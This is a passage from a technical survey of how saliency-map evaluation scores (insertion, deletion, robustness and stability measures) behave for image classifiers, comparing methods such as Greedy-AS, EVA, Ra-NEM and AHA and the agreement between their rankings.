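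Kamath and colleagues replace each value in the map with the average over its neighbourhood before computing rank correlation. They prove that this averaging never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps. If an importance of 1 moves to the next pixel in a row, one pixel changes by −1 and its neighbour by +1, a distance of 1.41. Averaging over three pixels cancels most of this change and reduces the distance to 0.47.

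For random noise on ImageNet, the locality-sensitive measure with w = 3 raised the score for integrated gradients from 0.26 to 0.71, and for the plain gradient from 0.38 to 0.79. These values are less impressive given that two unrelated maps with scattered top pixels would score about 0.6 by chance. With w = 3, each top pixel covers a window of 49 pixels, so 1,000 pixels scattered at random over a 224 × 224 image cover about 60% of it. The chance level is lower for maps whose top pixels cluster, so an evaluator should compute it for the maps being evaluated.

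Kamath and colleagues also propose choosing the top pixels so that no two are close together, which raised the result for integrated gradients to 0.84. But spreading the pixels out makes their windows cover more of the image, so it raises the chance level too.

The survey of human viewers adds little support for the locality-sensitive measure. About 70% of the responses were counted as agreeing with it, but these included everyone who found the two maps the same, could relate both to the image, or preferred the perturbed one. Only a preference for the original map counted in favour of ordinary overlap. The survey also tested what looks sensible to people, which doesn't show what the classifier used.

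### Comparing only images that the classifier treats alike

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to how the perturbed images are chosen, not how the maps are compared. A classifier may respond very differently to two images that look alike to a person. When they added uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, the classifier got about half of the noisy copies wrong, and when they raised the limit to 0.06, it got 85% wrong. If the output changes that much, the map should probably change too.

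They call an image x̃ similar to x only if it meets two conditions:

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ

F_y is the logit of the predicted class, so the first condition limits the change in the output and the second limits the change in the image. The measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average Euclidean distance between the map of x and the maps of similar images. Despite the name, a lower OSR is better because it means the map is more stable.

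A generative adversarial network (GAN), trained separately for each image, produces the similar images. Its generator turns random numbers into images, and its discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The real images are about 1,500 copies of the original image, so the generator learns to produce near-copies of it. Extra terms in the training objective keep the predicted class the same and control the logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels.

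The procedure does not quite match the definition. The definition allows a logit gap of at most δ, but the printed penalty applies only to drops smaller than δ and pushes them up towards δ. The training also does not enforce the limit ρ. OSR users should check both conditions on the generated images and discard those that fail.

Kiourti and colleagues compared a well-trained and a badly trained classifier on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both classifiers, but average sensitivity did not. Average sensitivity ranked integrated gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 classifier and fourth for the bad one. On the X-rays, it ranked guided backpropagation third for the good classifier and last for the bad one.

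Kiourti and colleagues take the constant order as a sign that OSR measures the attribution method and not the classifier. But the order could also stay the same because the formula compares the maps' raw values, so a method that produces larger numbers tends to get a worse OSR with any classifier. A constant map would still get a perfect score.

They also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, which seems to contradict the 2019 results. They measured fidelity as the correlation between the total importance a map gives a random set of pixels and the drop in the logit when reference values replace those pixels. Integrated gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the image had higher fidelity but were less stable. Part of the difference may come from that multiplication. For a linear classifier and a reference value of zero, a pixel's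 gradient times its value equals the drop in the score when the pixel is replaced, but the gradient alone does not. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues had advised comparing maps that include the multiplication separately from maps that don't.

Changes in the output can also matter when comparing classifiers. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) finds that training on adversarial perturbations makes maps more stable under noise but less stable on a measure that accounts for the change in output.

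### Stable maps with poor deletion scores

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) compares saliency methods for segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. Its deletion test replaces the highest-scoring 20% of the pixels inside an object with mean values and records the relative drop in the object's class probability. A larger drop is better. It measures stability as the average correlation between the maps before and after slight noise, blur, a flip, or a change in brightness or contrast.

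The method with the best deletion results, a form of occlusion that masks one region of the image at a time, was the least stable. Its deletion results on the two datasets were 0.453 and 0.522, and its stability was 0.827 and 0.821. A method that multiplies gradients by the network's activations had a stability of 0.978 on both datasets but deletion results of only 0.223 and 0.287. A combination of the two methods fell between them on both measures. The masking method has an advantage on deletion because it builds its map from nearly the same measurement that the deletion test uses. It also had the lowest insertion results of the four methods, so the results don't show a simple trade-off between stability and faithfulness.

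In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) study classifiers that recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. They measure stability as the cosine similarity between the saliency map for a wafer image and the maps for five copies with slight rotations, shifts or noise. They use Grad-CAM to produce the maps for three of the networks. For the fourth, ViT-Tiny, they use attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers.

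| Network and method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.845 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.893 |
| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.834 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.891 |

DenseNet121 has the worst deletion score and almost the best stability. Its Grad-CAM maps mostly show a blob in a lower corner of the wafer, whatever the defect, so they are close to the constant map described above. The correlation between these maps and the positions of the defective pixels was 0.015, compared with 0.318 for attention rollout.

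The stability test also penalises maps that follow the defect, because rotating or shifting a wafer moves the defect and any map that marks it. A map that shows a fixed blob can stay the same. Jia and colleagues conclude that stability does not imply faithfulness and that stability scores must be read together with deletion and insertion scores. When a test moves the image, an evaluator could reverse that movement in the new map before comparing it with the original map.

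The deletion scores in this comparison depend on the value used to replace deleted pixels, which was zero. When Jia and colleagues used a blurred copy of the image instead, attention rollout's deletion score rose from 0.221 to 0.693 in the one training run they tested. ResNet18 then had the best (lowest) score, 0.559, and DenseNet121 was slightly better than attention rollout at 0.681.

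## Explanation methods built to optimise a score

The four methods below search directly for saliency maps with good scores, instead of computing a map first and scoring it afterwards. Greedy-AS and EVA look for pixels that are easy to attack, while Ra-NEM and AHA train a network to produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores. Optimisation favours anything that improves the score, including effects that the score's inventors did not foresee, so the resulting maps are also evidence about the score itself.

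### Greedy-AS

Hsieh and colleagues designed Greedy-AS in 2020 to optimise their own robustness scores. One version searches for the set of pixels with the lowest Robustness-Sr, and the other for the set with the highest Robustness-S̄r. A photograph has too many possible sets of pixels to try them all, so the simplest shortcut is a greedy search, which starts with no pixels marked and repeatedly marks the one that improves the score most.

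Greedy search fails when pixels matter only in combination. Suppose an image has three pixels, and the classifier keeps its prediction as long as pixel 1 or pixel 2 stays above 0.5. Both start at 1, and pixel 3 has no effect. An attack on any single pixel fails. If the evaluator records a size of 3 for each failed attack, all three pixels get the same score at the first step, even though an attack on pixels 1 and 2 together succeeds with a size of 0.71.

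Greedy-AS avoids this by estimating each pixel's Banzhaf value, which is the average change in the score when that pixel joins a random subset of the others. Pixels 2 and 3 form four subsets, counting the empty one. Adding pixel 1 lowers the score from 3 to 0.71 in the two subsets that contain pixel 2 and changes nothing in the other two, so its Banzhaf value is −1.15. Pixel 2 gets the same value and pixel 3 gets 0. The steps are:

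1. Sample 5,000 random subsets of the pixels not yet marked.
2. Add each subset to the pixels already marked, and measure the robustness score of the combined set with the PGD attack and binary search.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts this score from the pixels in the subset. Its coefficients estimate the Banzhaf values.
4. Mark the 5% of pixels with the best coefficients, meaning the lowest for Robustness-Sr or the highest for Robustness-S̄r.
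5. Repeat until enough pixels are marked.

A sample of 5,000 subsets is enough to fit a coefficient for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, too many to fit separately with that sample, so the pixels have to be grouped.

Hsieh and colleagues compared Greedy-AS with the plain greedy search and with a one-step version that fits the regression once and ranks every pixel by it. These are the areas under the curves:

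| Dataset and score | Greedy-AS | Plain greedy | One-step Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Robustness-S̄r (higher is better) | 98.01 | 83.57 | 86.37 |
| MNIST, Robustness-Sr (lower is better) | 82.81 | 171.56 | 83.59 |
| ImageNet, Robustness-S̄r (higher is better) | 31.62 | 21.16 | 24.54 |
| ImageNet, Robustness-Sr (lower is better) | 43.97 | 58.45 | 47.07 |

On MNIST, a single regression accounts for nearly all of the improvement in Robustness-Sr, but repeating the regression improves Robustness-S̄r much further. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that repetition gives more weight to interactions with the pixels already marked. The plain gradient, which optimises neither score, reached 88.00 on Robustness-S̄r for MNIST and beat both reduced versions, so optimising a score poorly can give a worse result than not optimising it at all.

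Fel and colleagues report that Greedy-AS can need more than 50,000 attacks for one explanation, which matches 5,000 subsets at each of ten steps. They give its running time for 100 ImageNet photographs as 18,005 seconds in one table and 180,056 seconds in another, so each map took either 3 or 30 minutes.

### EVA

Fel and colleagues introduced EVA in 2022 to reduce this cost and to replace attacks, which can miss a successful perturbation, with formal verification. Its central quantity is the adversarial overlap:

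AO(x, B) = max [f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ)] over all δ in B and all classes c′ ≠ c

Here c is the predicted class and B is a ball, the set of all perturbations up to a chosen size. The overlap is positive if some perturbation in the ball changes the prediction. Unlike Robustness-Sr, the overlap fixes the maximum size of the perturbation and measures how far another class's score can rise above that of c.

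1. With every pixel free to change, compute a verified upper bound on the overlap. This is the highest score that any other class could reach minus the lowest score that the predicted class could fall to.
2. Freeze one region at its original values and compute the bound again.
3. Take the drop in the bound as the region's importance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every region.

The experiments use a 12 × 12 grid, so each map requires 145 bounds. The 144 bounds for the frozen regions can be computed in parallel.

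In the earlier linear example, the weights were 3, 4 and 12 and the margin was 13. If each pixel can change by up to 1, the overlap with all pixels free is 3 + 4 + 12 − 13 = 6. Freezing pixel 3 lowers the overlap by 12, to −6, and this drop is the pixel's importance. Pixels 1 and 2 have importances of 3 and 4. For a linear classifier, EVA therefore ranks the pixels as the plain gradient does. The two rankings can differ in deep networks, but in the 2022 tests EVA was only slightly better on Robustness-Sr, with 0.069 against 0.071 on MNIST and 0.758 against 0.769 on ImageNet.

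Freezing one region at a time can also miss important pixels. Suppose that lowering either of two pixels changes the prediction equally well. Freezing either one leaves the overlap unchanged, because the attack can use the other, so EVA gives both an importance of zero.

Fel and colleagues prove that EVA is optimal for Robustness-Sr from a certain point on the curve. They assume that there is a single closest successful perturbation, which excludes this case, and that the ball is just large enough to contain that perturbation. Under these assumptions, EVA ranks the pixels that the perturbation changes above all others, and Robustness-Sr is as low as possible once all of those pixels are marked. In the linear example, the closest perturbation changes all three pixels, so the guarantee applies only when every pixel is marked, where all maps have the same score.

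On ImageNet, EVA loses its guarantee because Fel and colleagues verified only the last layers of the network VGG-16. They used random perturbations to record the lowest and highest value of each of the 4,096 units in a late layer, then verified the remaining layers as if no perturbation could take a unit outside its recorded range. A perturbation they didn't sample could take a unit outside that range, so the final bound may miss one that changes the prediction.

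Verification matters more for some of EVA's scores than for others. On MNIST, switching from the simplest verification method to the tightest raised the insertion score from 0.588 to 0.736. Replacing verification with random sampling gave an insertion score of 0.621 and took 11 times as long. But the sampled version had a slightly better Robustness-Sr, 0.067 against 0.069, so a good robustness score did not depend on EVA's guarantee.

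### Ra-NEM

An insertion score is the average class probability over all values of k when the classifier sees only the top k pixels. Møller and colleagues (October 2026) use this to train on the score without computing whole curves. If each training step picks k at random and raises the probability for that k, the steps together raise the area. Their method, Ra-NEM, adds a masking network to a frozen classifier. The masking network reads the classifier's internal values and outputs an importance for every pixel. Training works as follows:

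1. Produce a map for a training image, with the value a_i for pixel i.
2. Draw six values of k, one from each sixth of the range from 1 to 50,176.
3. For each k, add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every a_i and keep the k pixels with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing pixels one at a time without replacement, with chances proportional to exp(a_i).
4. Replace the other pixels with zero, noise or a blurred copy, chosen at random.
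5. Run the classifier on the result, and adjust the masking network to raise the probability of the class predicted for the original image.

A pixel is either in the top k or not, so the selection has no useful gradient. Ra-NEM therefore runs the classifier with a mask of zeros and ones, but computes the gradient as if the mask changed smoothly around the cut-off.

Training on 10,000 photographs took between 12 and 16 minutes per classifier. A new map then takes about 0.004 seconds, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE. For ResNet50, training took as long as producing about 76 RISE maps.

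Ra-NEM's average lead over RISE on the insertion score minus the deletion score (0.494 against 0.422) conceals large differences between the four classifiers:

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 0.506 | 0.336 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 |

Most of Ra-NEM's lead comes from ConvNeXt and ViT, where RISE did badly. On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth. Møller and colleagues think the main reason is that Ra-NEM only predicts a map, whereas most of its rivals use the classifier's output for the image. On ResNet50, the lead over RISE did not reach their threshold for significance. Five further training runs gave results from 0.581 to 0.602, all below the published 0.607 but above RISE. With one value of k per image instead of six, the result was 0.520, below RISE.

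Ra-NEM also had the best average stability, with a sensitivity of 0.152. However, this test used only 100 images, and other methods were more stable on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. In a randomisation test, Møller and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones. The average Spearman correlation between the maps before and after was 0.051, so the maps changed almost completely. They conclude that Ra-NEM depends on how the classifier works and has not learned a shortcut such as outlining the object.

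The test cannot rule out that shortcut, because the masking network gets its input from the classifier. A masking network that only outlined objects would still need the classifier's trained features to find them, so randomising the classifier's weights would scramble its maps too.

### AHA, a learned ranking of regions

*Learn to Rank* (April 2026) trains a similar network, called AHA, on approximations of both curves. Its explainer has its own general-purpose vision model and takes the image and a class as input. The main differences from Ra-NEM are that AHA ranks regions during training instead of single pixels, and that it makes the sorting itself smooth:

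1. Produce a map for a training image.
2. Divide the map into a grid with between 7 and 28 cells per side, shift the grid at random, and average the values in each cell.
3. Sort the cells softly, by computing what share of each cell belongs at each rank.
4. Add up the shares for the first k ranks. This gives a mask with values between 0 and 1.
5. Use masks of 16 sizes to blend the image with a reference image, and run the classifier on the blends.
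6. Adjust the explainer to lower the deletion area, raise the insertion area and avoid isolated peaks in the map.

AHA does the soft sorting by comparing each cell's value with evenly spaced target values, one for each rank. It turns the squared differences into a table of weights, then rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1. A setting called the temperature controls how soft the result is. With two cells, a temperature of 0.1 and no added noise, values of 0.9 and 0.5 give the first cell 88% of the top rank. Values of 0.75 and 0.70 give it only 56%, so the mask for the top cell would erase roughly half of each cell. *Learn to Rank* argues that soft sorting rewards clear gaps between important and unimportant regions, even though the final scores depend only on the order.

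The paper tests AHA on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a vision transformer, averaging over black, grey and blurred references. AHA's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.473. TIS, which removes groups of image patches and does not train on the curves, scored 0.496. AHA reached 0.527 after three further optimisation steps on each test image. Those steps use the same objective as the training, so they tune each map to the test that scores it.

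Training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. A map then takes 0.016 seconds, or 0.547 with the three extra steps. Without those steps, the time saved makes up for the training after about 1,200 maps compared with MDA, which optimises the scores separately for each image, and after about 14,000 compared with TIS.

### Building and scoring a map with the same attack

Hsieh and colleagues use PGD both to choose Greedy-AS's pixels and to score the resulting map, so whatever PGD misses affects both the map and its score. In the earlier example where PGD overlooks pixel 3, the best one to mark, Greedy-AS would mark pixel 2 first. A test with the same attack would give that map 3.25 and record a failure for the better map, which marks pixel 3.

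Selection adds to the bias because Greedy-AS chooses its pixels using thousands of estimates and therefore favours sets on which the attack happened to work unusually well. If PGD always starts from an unchanged image, the scoring run repeats the same steps and gets the same lucky result.

An ablation by Fel and colleagues suggests that Greedy-AS's lead over EVA (0.061 against 0.069 on MNIST) probably does not come from the shared attack alone. Greedy-AO searches in the same way and also uses attacks, but optimises the adversarial overlap instead of the perturbation size. On ImageNet its Robustness-Sr was 0.752, close to EVA's 0.758 and far from Greedy-AS's 0.612. If both greedy methods used the same attack, most of Greedy-AS's lead on ImageNet came from optimising the exact quantity that the test measures.

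A shared reference value could bias insertion and deletion in a similar way, but Ra-NEM shows little sign of it. On ConvNeXt, a version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on a test that used zero and blur, while the version trained with all three scored 0.468.

### What a win on the target score shows

Hsieh and colleagues admit that Greedy-AS's success on the robustness scores "might not be surprising", since they designed the method for those scores. Its success shows that the search works, but the search would work just as well if the scores measured something other than faithfulness. Calling the winning map faithful therefore assumes that the scores measure faithfulness, which is the point in dispute. Møller and colleagues make this assumption explicit when they call direct optimisation a principled approach if faithfulness, as the curves define it, is a desirable property.

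*Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) generates formulas for saliency maps that suit a chosen score, and presents this as a way to eliminate human bias. But a person still chooses the score, and if they choose badly, a useless map can score well.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, demonstrated this with a map they called Fake-CAM. It is 1 at every pixel except the top-left one, which is 0, so it contains no information about the prediction. They tested it on two scores, both computed by multiplying the image by the map and running the classifier on the product. Average drop is the average percentage by which the confidence falls, counting a rise as zero. Average increase is the percentage of images for which the confidence rises.

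Multiplying a photograph by its Fake-CAM map leaves the photograph almost unchanged. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM's average drop with a ResNet-50 was 0.38%, compared with 32.99% for Grad-CAM and 8.61% for the best real method. Fake-CAM also had the highest average increase on four of the six networks tested. A tiny change to the image raises the confidence about as often as it lowers it, and average increase doesn't measure the size of the rise.

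Fake-CAM scored poorly on deletion for all six networks, because nearly all the values in its map are tied and give no useful order for deleting pixels. Insertion was less reliable. For example, on VGG-16 Fake-CAM scored 35.70 and Grad-CAM only 19.56. Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score that also penalises large maps, and Fake-CAM gets almost zero on it. A map also gains points on this score if it stays the same when recomputed on the masked image, as any constant map does. A small fixed blob in the centre would therefore lose points only through its average drop.

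Average drop and average increase are the two measures that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left out, but *Learn to Rank* still reports both.

The insertion metric can also be exploited. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises a nested series of masks for each image so that the class score is high at every mask size. The resulting maps had the highest insertion scores on every classifier tested, but they were fragmented, and the same optimisation could make the classifier predict the target class from an all-black input. A black input contains no evidence for any class, so the prediction is presumably an artefact of the mask.

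The paper then identified the internal channels behind the original prediction by switching them off one at a time until the class probability fell below half. With those channels off, the maps kept about 80% of their insertion score, so the inserted pixels were producing the class largely through features that had not supported the original prediction.

AHA uses regions instead of single pixels, partly to prevent such exploits. Ra-NEM selects single pixels, and Møller and colleagues do not report testing it for them. The problem may be less severe in Ra-NEM because it has to predict its maps and cannot tailor a pattern to each test image.

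### Success on other scores

Researchers usually answer the charge of circularity by arguing that a method captures something general if it also does well on scores it was not built to optimise. Hsieh and colleagues therefore tested Greedy-AS on insertion and deletion. It ranked first on both metrics on MNIST and on insertion on ImageNet. SHAP had a better deletion score on ImageNet, which they suspected was due to artefacts.

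This evidence is useful but weaker than it looks. Hsieh and colleagues see a rough link between the robustness scores and insertion and deletion, and the closer that link is, the less independent the check. They also accepted the deletion score when Greedy-AS scored best and doubted it when SHAP did. When Fel and colleagues tested nine methods on a different MNIST network, Greedy-AS had the worst insertion and deletion scores.

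*Learn to Rank* reports three further checks of AHA. Without extra steps, AHA beat MDA on ROAD (0.555 against 0.498) but trailed it on a score that accounts for the map's magnitudes (0.471 against 0.497). Both tests remove or restore pixels in the map's order, so they closely resemble the score AHA optimises. The third check compares the map with the object's outline, which measures plausibility. Ra-NEM's good stability is also weak evidence for the method, because a constant map would be even more stable.

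In a transfer experiment, *Learn to Rank* used maps from an explainer trained for one vision transformer to explain another. The insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.650, compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained for the classifier being explained. MDA, optimised on that classifier for each image, reached 0.624. The two transformers may rely on much the same evidence. The result also shows that a map made without any information about a classifier can score higher than one optimised on it, perhaps because marking the main object is usually enough.

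The best way to avoid judging a method by the score it optimises is to use a test with a known answer. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that attribution methods, including his own, were of little use to real users in complex cases but good enough to reveal biases in simple ones. *Learn to Rank* set up a simple case by adding a white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and retraining a classifier on them. The classifier's accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%.

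An AHA explainer trained on the original classifier first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Over five optimisation steps against the retrained classifier, its map moved towards the circle. In this test, improving the insertion and deletion scores led to a feature that the classifier had learned to use, but the experimenters had planted that feature as a single, conspicuous shortcut.

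## Comparing the rankings that the scores give

If insertion, deletion and the two robustness scores all measure faithfulness, they should rank attribution methods in roughly the same order. In 2020, Hsieh and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this. We can check whether the rankings agree using their tables and several later comparisons.

### The lower-bound argument

Hsieh and colleagues argue that optimising the robustness scores roughly amounts to optimising a lower bound on the insertion and deletion scores. An adversarial perturbation is the worst change that anyone can make to a set of pixels. Replacing those pixels with grey or noise is only one possible change, so it should lower the class score by no more than the worst change does. In symbols,

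min f(x + δ) ≤ f(x with the pixels in S replaced)

where the minimum covers every change δ that is confined to the set S and no larger than ε. The inequality is guaranteed only if the replacement is itself no larger than ε.

For insertion, S contains the unmarked pixels and a high class score is good, so raising the left side helps by forcing the right side up. For deletion, S contains the marked pixels and a low class score is good, but the right side can stay high when the left side falls. So even when the replacement is small enough, the argument links only Robustness-S̄r with insertion, and not Robustness-Sr with deletion.

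The replacement in an insertion or deletion test is seldom as small as the perturbations that the robustness scores measure. The best Robustness-S̄r on MNIST in 2020 was an area of 98.01 over 40 percentage points, or an average perturbation of 2.45. Turning one white pixel black is a change of 1, and turning seven black is a change of √7, or 2.65. An insertion test that shows 5% of a digit replaces about 745 pixels. On ImageNet the best average was 0.79, and turning a single mid-grey pixel black is a change of 0.87 even on a scale from 0 to 1.

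The linear classifier from the section on robustness scores makes the gap concrete. Let g = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 12x₃ − 6, with "bird" predicted as long as g is above zero. For the image (5, 1, 0), g is 13. With a black reference, removing pixel 1 lowers g by 15, removing pixel 2 lowers it by 4, and removing pixel 3 changes nothing. Deletion therefore favours the ranking 1, 2, 3. The robustness scores depend only on the weights and the margin of 13, so they favour 3, 2, 1. Here are the scores of both rankings, with g rescaled to run from 0 for the black image to 1 for the full image:

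| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Robustness-Sr (lower is better) | Robustness-S̄r (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 5.27 | 1.06 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 2.07 | 3.47 |

Each ranking is the best possible on two of the scores and the worst possible on the other two. A map that marks only pixel 3 has a Robustness-S̄r of 2.6, so no change to pixels 1 and 2 smaller than 2.6 can alter the prediction. Replacing those two pixels with black is a change of √26, about 5.1, and lowers g to −6. The lower-bound argument fails here even though the classifier has no interactions between pixels and the robustness scores are exact.

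### Nine methods in 2020

Hsieh and colleagues computed all four scores for the same maps of 100 ImageNet photographs, using uniform noise as the reference value for insertion and deletion. Leave-one-out, in the table below, replaces one feature at a time and records the drop in the class score. The areas under the insertion and deletion curves are too large to come from probabilities, so they presumably come from raw class scores.

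| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Robustness-Sr (lower is better) | Robustness-S̄r (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 219.52 | 183.66 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| Plain gradient | 276.78 | 86.16 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Counterfactual | 281.12 | 97.33 | 46.10 | 27.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 256.51 | 109.94 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| Expected gradients | 244.88 | 150.81 | 48.82 | 26.88 |
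| Random ranking | 314.82 | 31.73 | 56.11 | 17.98 |
| Leave-one-out | 290.10 | 63.90 | 58.46 | 22.29 |
| SHAP | 143.27 | 28.06 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Mask optimisation | 615.13 | 135.98 | 158.01 | 21.56 |

SHAP has by far the best deletion score, but it does slightly worse than a random ranking on insertion and Robustness-Sr, and only slightly better than random on Robustness-S̄r.

Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP's deletion score comes from adversarial artefacts, features that are vulnerable to perturbations but meaningless to a person. They note that SHAP's maps look noisy and that earlier work had found deletion to favour such features. This could explain SHAP's poor insertion score, but it is hard to reconcile with the robustness scores. If SHAP marked pixels that were vulnerable to small perturbations, its Robustness-Sr would be low, but it is higher than that of a random ranking.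 Any artefact would therefore have to appear only under large changes, such as replacement with noise. The noisy look of the maps is evidence about their plausibility rather than their faithfulness. Scattered noise alone doesn't explain SHAP's deletion score either, because a random ranking also scatters the noise and has a deletion score of 314.82.

*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) treats insertion as the primary score and deletion as an auxiliary one, on the grounds that the adversarial characteristics of neural networks can make deletion misleading. But insertion is hardly safer, since *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that most of the insertion score comes from images far from the training data.

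The tables also make it possible to compute the Spearman correlation between the rankings, with the best method first in each. The last two columns use the same nine methods on MNIST digits, once with noise as the reference value and once with black:

| Pair of scores | ImageNet | ImageNet without SHAP | MNIST, noise | MNIST, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
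| Deletion and Robustness-Sr | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Insertion and Robustness-S̄r | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

On ImageNet, SHAP accounts for much of the disagreement between deletion and the other scores. Most of the remaining disagreement between insertion and deletion comes from mask optimisation, which ranks third on insertion and last on deletion.

On MNIST, whether the robustness scores agree with insertion and deletion depends largely on the reference value. With a black reference, insertion and deletion agree closely with each other but only weakly with the robustness scores. This is because the robustness scores can reward a map for marking the black background of a digit, while insertion and deletion cannot. All the scores agree better with a noise reference, probably because noise changes the background too.

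The plain gradient ranks second on both robustness scores for ImageNet and third on both for MNIST, which is better than its reputation as a simple baseline would suggest. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to its not using a reference value. A more direct reason is that the PGD attack follows the gradient, and for a linear classifier, ranking the pixels by the size of their gradient gives the best possible score on both measures.

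Some of these ranks are uncertain because the sample has only 100 photographs. Greedy-AS optimises Robustness-Sr, but its results on that score were not significantly different from those of the plain gradient or the counterfactual method. On deletion, its results were not significantly different from those of these two methods or integrated gradients.

### Eleven methods in 2022

Fel and colleagues published a second set of scores in 2022 when they tested EVA. They averaged each score over 500 images and also used noise as the reference value. They computed Robustness-Sr but not Robustness-S̄r. VarGrad, in the table below, takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps differently. These are the results for ImageNet with the network VGG-16:

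| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Robustness-Sr (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.612 |
| EVA | 0.070 | 0.289 | 0.758 |
| Plain gradient | 0.057 | 0.126 | 0.769 |
| VarGrad | 0.098 | 0.201 | 0.787 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.074 | 0.285 | 0.800 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.809 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.813 |
| Gradient × image | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.814 |
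| Grad-CAM | 0.073 | 0.232 | 0.817 |
| RISE | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.818 |
| Occlusion | 0.100 | 0.266 | 0.821 |

Greedy-AS has the best Robustness-Sr and the worst insertion score, while RISE ranks third on insertion and tenth on Robustness-Sr. Greedy-AS ranked first on insertion for ImageNet in the 2020 tests, so it does not always rank last. The two studies used different networks, and Fel and colleagues ran Greedy-AS with 1,000 sampled subsets per step instead of 5,000.

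The ranks exaggerate some differences between methods. Every method except Greedy-AS has a Robustness-Sr between 0.758 and 0.821, and only 0.009 separates sixth place from tenth. SmoothGrad ranks sixth on Robustness-Sr, ahead of RISE, and only eighth on insertion, although Fel and colleagues write that both methods do well on all the fidelity metrics but collapse on robustness.

The next table gives the Spearman correlations between the rankings on all three datasets. Tied methods share the average of their ranks. The values in brackets exclude Greedy-AS, which chooses its pixels with the same attack that the evaluation uses to score them.

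| Pair of scores | MNIST (9 methods) | CIFAR-10 (11 methods) | ImageNet (11 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.85 (0.79) | −0.38 (−0.30) | −0.31 (−0.60) |
| Deletion and Robustness-Sr | 0.34 (0.92) | 0.42 (0.64) | 0.11 (0.32) |
| Insertion and Robustness-Sr | 0.33 (0.90) | −0.12 (−0.10) | −0.16 (0.12) |

On MNIST, leaving out one method turns a weak correlation between deletion and Robustness-Sr into a nearly perfect one. On ImageNet, leaving out one method changes the sign of the correlation between insertion and Robustness-Sr.

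Correlations across so few methods are weak evidence. With 11 methods, two unrelated rankings have a correlation above 0.62 or below −0.62 about one time in twenty. With nine methods, this threshold is 0.70. None of the ImageNet correlations reaches its threshold. For deletion and Robustness-Sr on ImageNet, the measured 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. These figures assume that the methods are independent, but five of the 11 are variants of the gradient and two are variants of Grad-CAM, so the evidence is even weaker. The high correlations on MNIST do pass their thresholds, but two of them do so only when Greedy-AS is excluded.

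In the ImageNet table, the four best methods on deletion are SmoothGrad, the plain gradient, gradient × image and integrated gradients, which all give each pixel its own value. They rank seventh to tenth on insertion, where the four best are EVA, Grad-CAM++, RISE and occlusion, which all mark regions. In 2022, *Making Sense of Dependence* reported the same contrast between sharp and spread-out maps. On MNIST, where an image is only 28 pixels wide, regions and pixels differ much less, and insertion and deletion largely agree.

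Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score does not settle such a conflict. On these ImageNet results, the difference gives the same ranking of all 11 methods as the insertion score alone, because the insertion scores span 0.242 and the deletion scores only 0.049. Both Møller and colleagues and *Learn to Rank* report this difference in 2026 as a measure of faithfulness. It is better to check the two scores separately, because the combined score can hide a complete disagreement between them.

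### Insertion and deletion in reverse order

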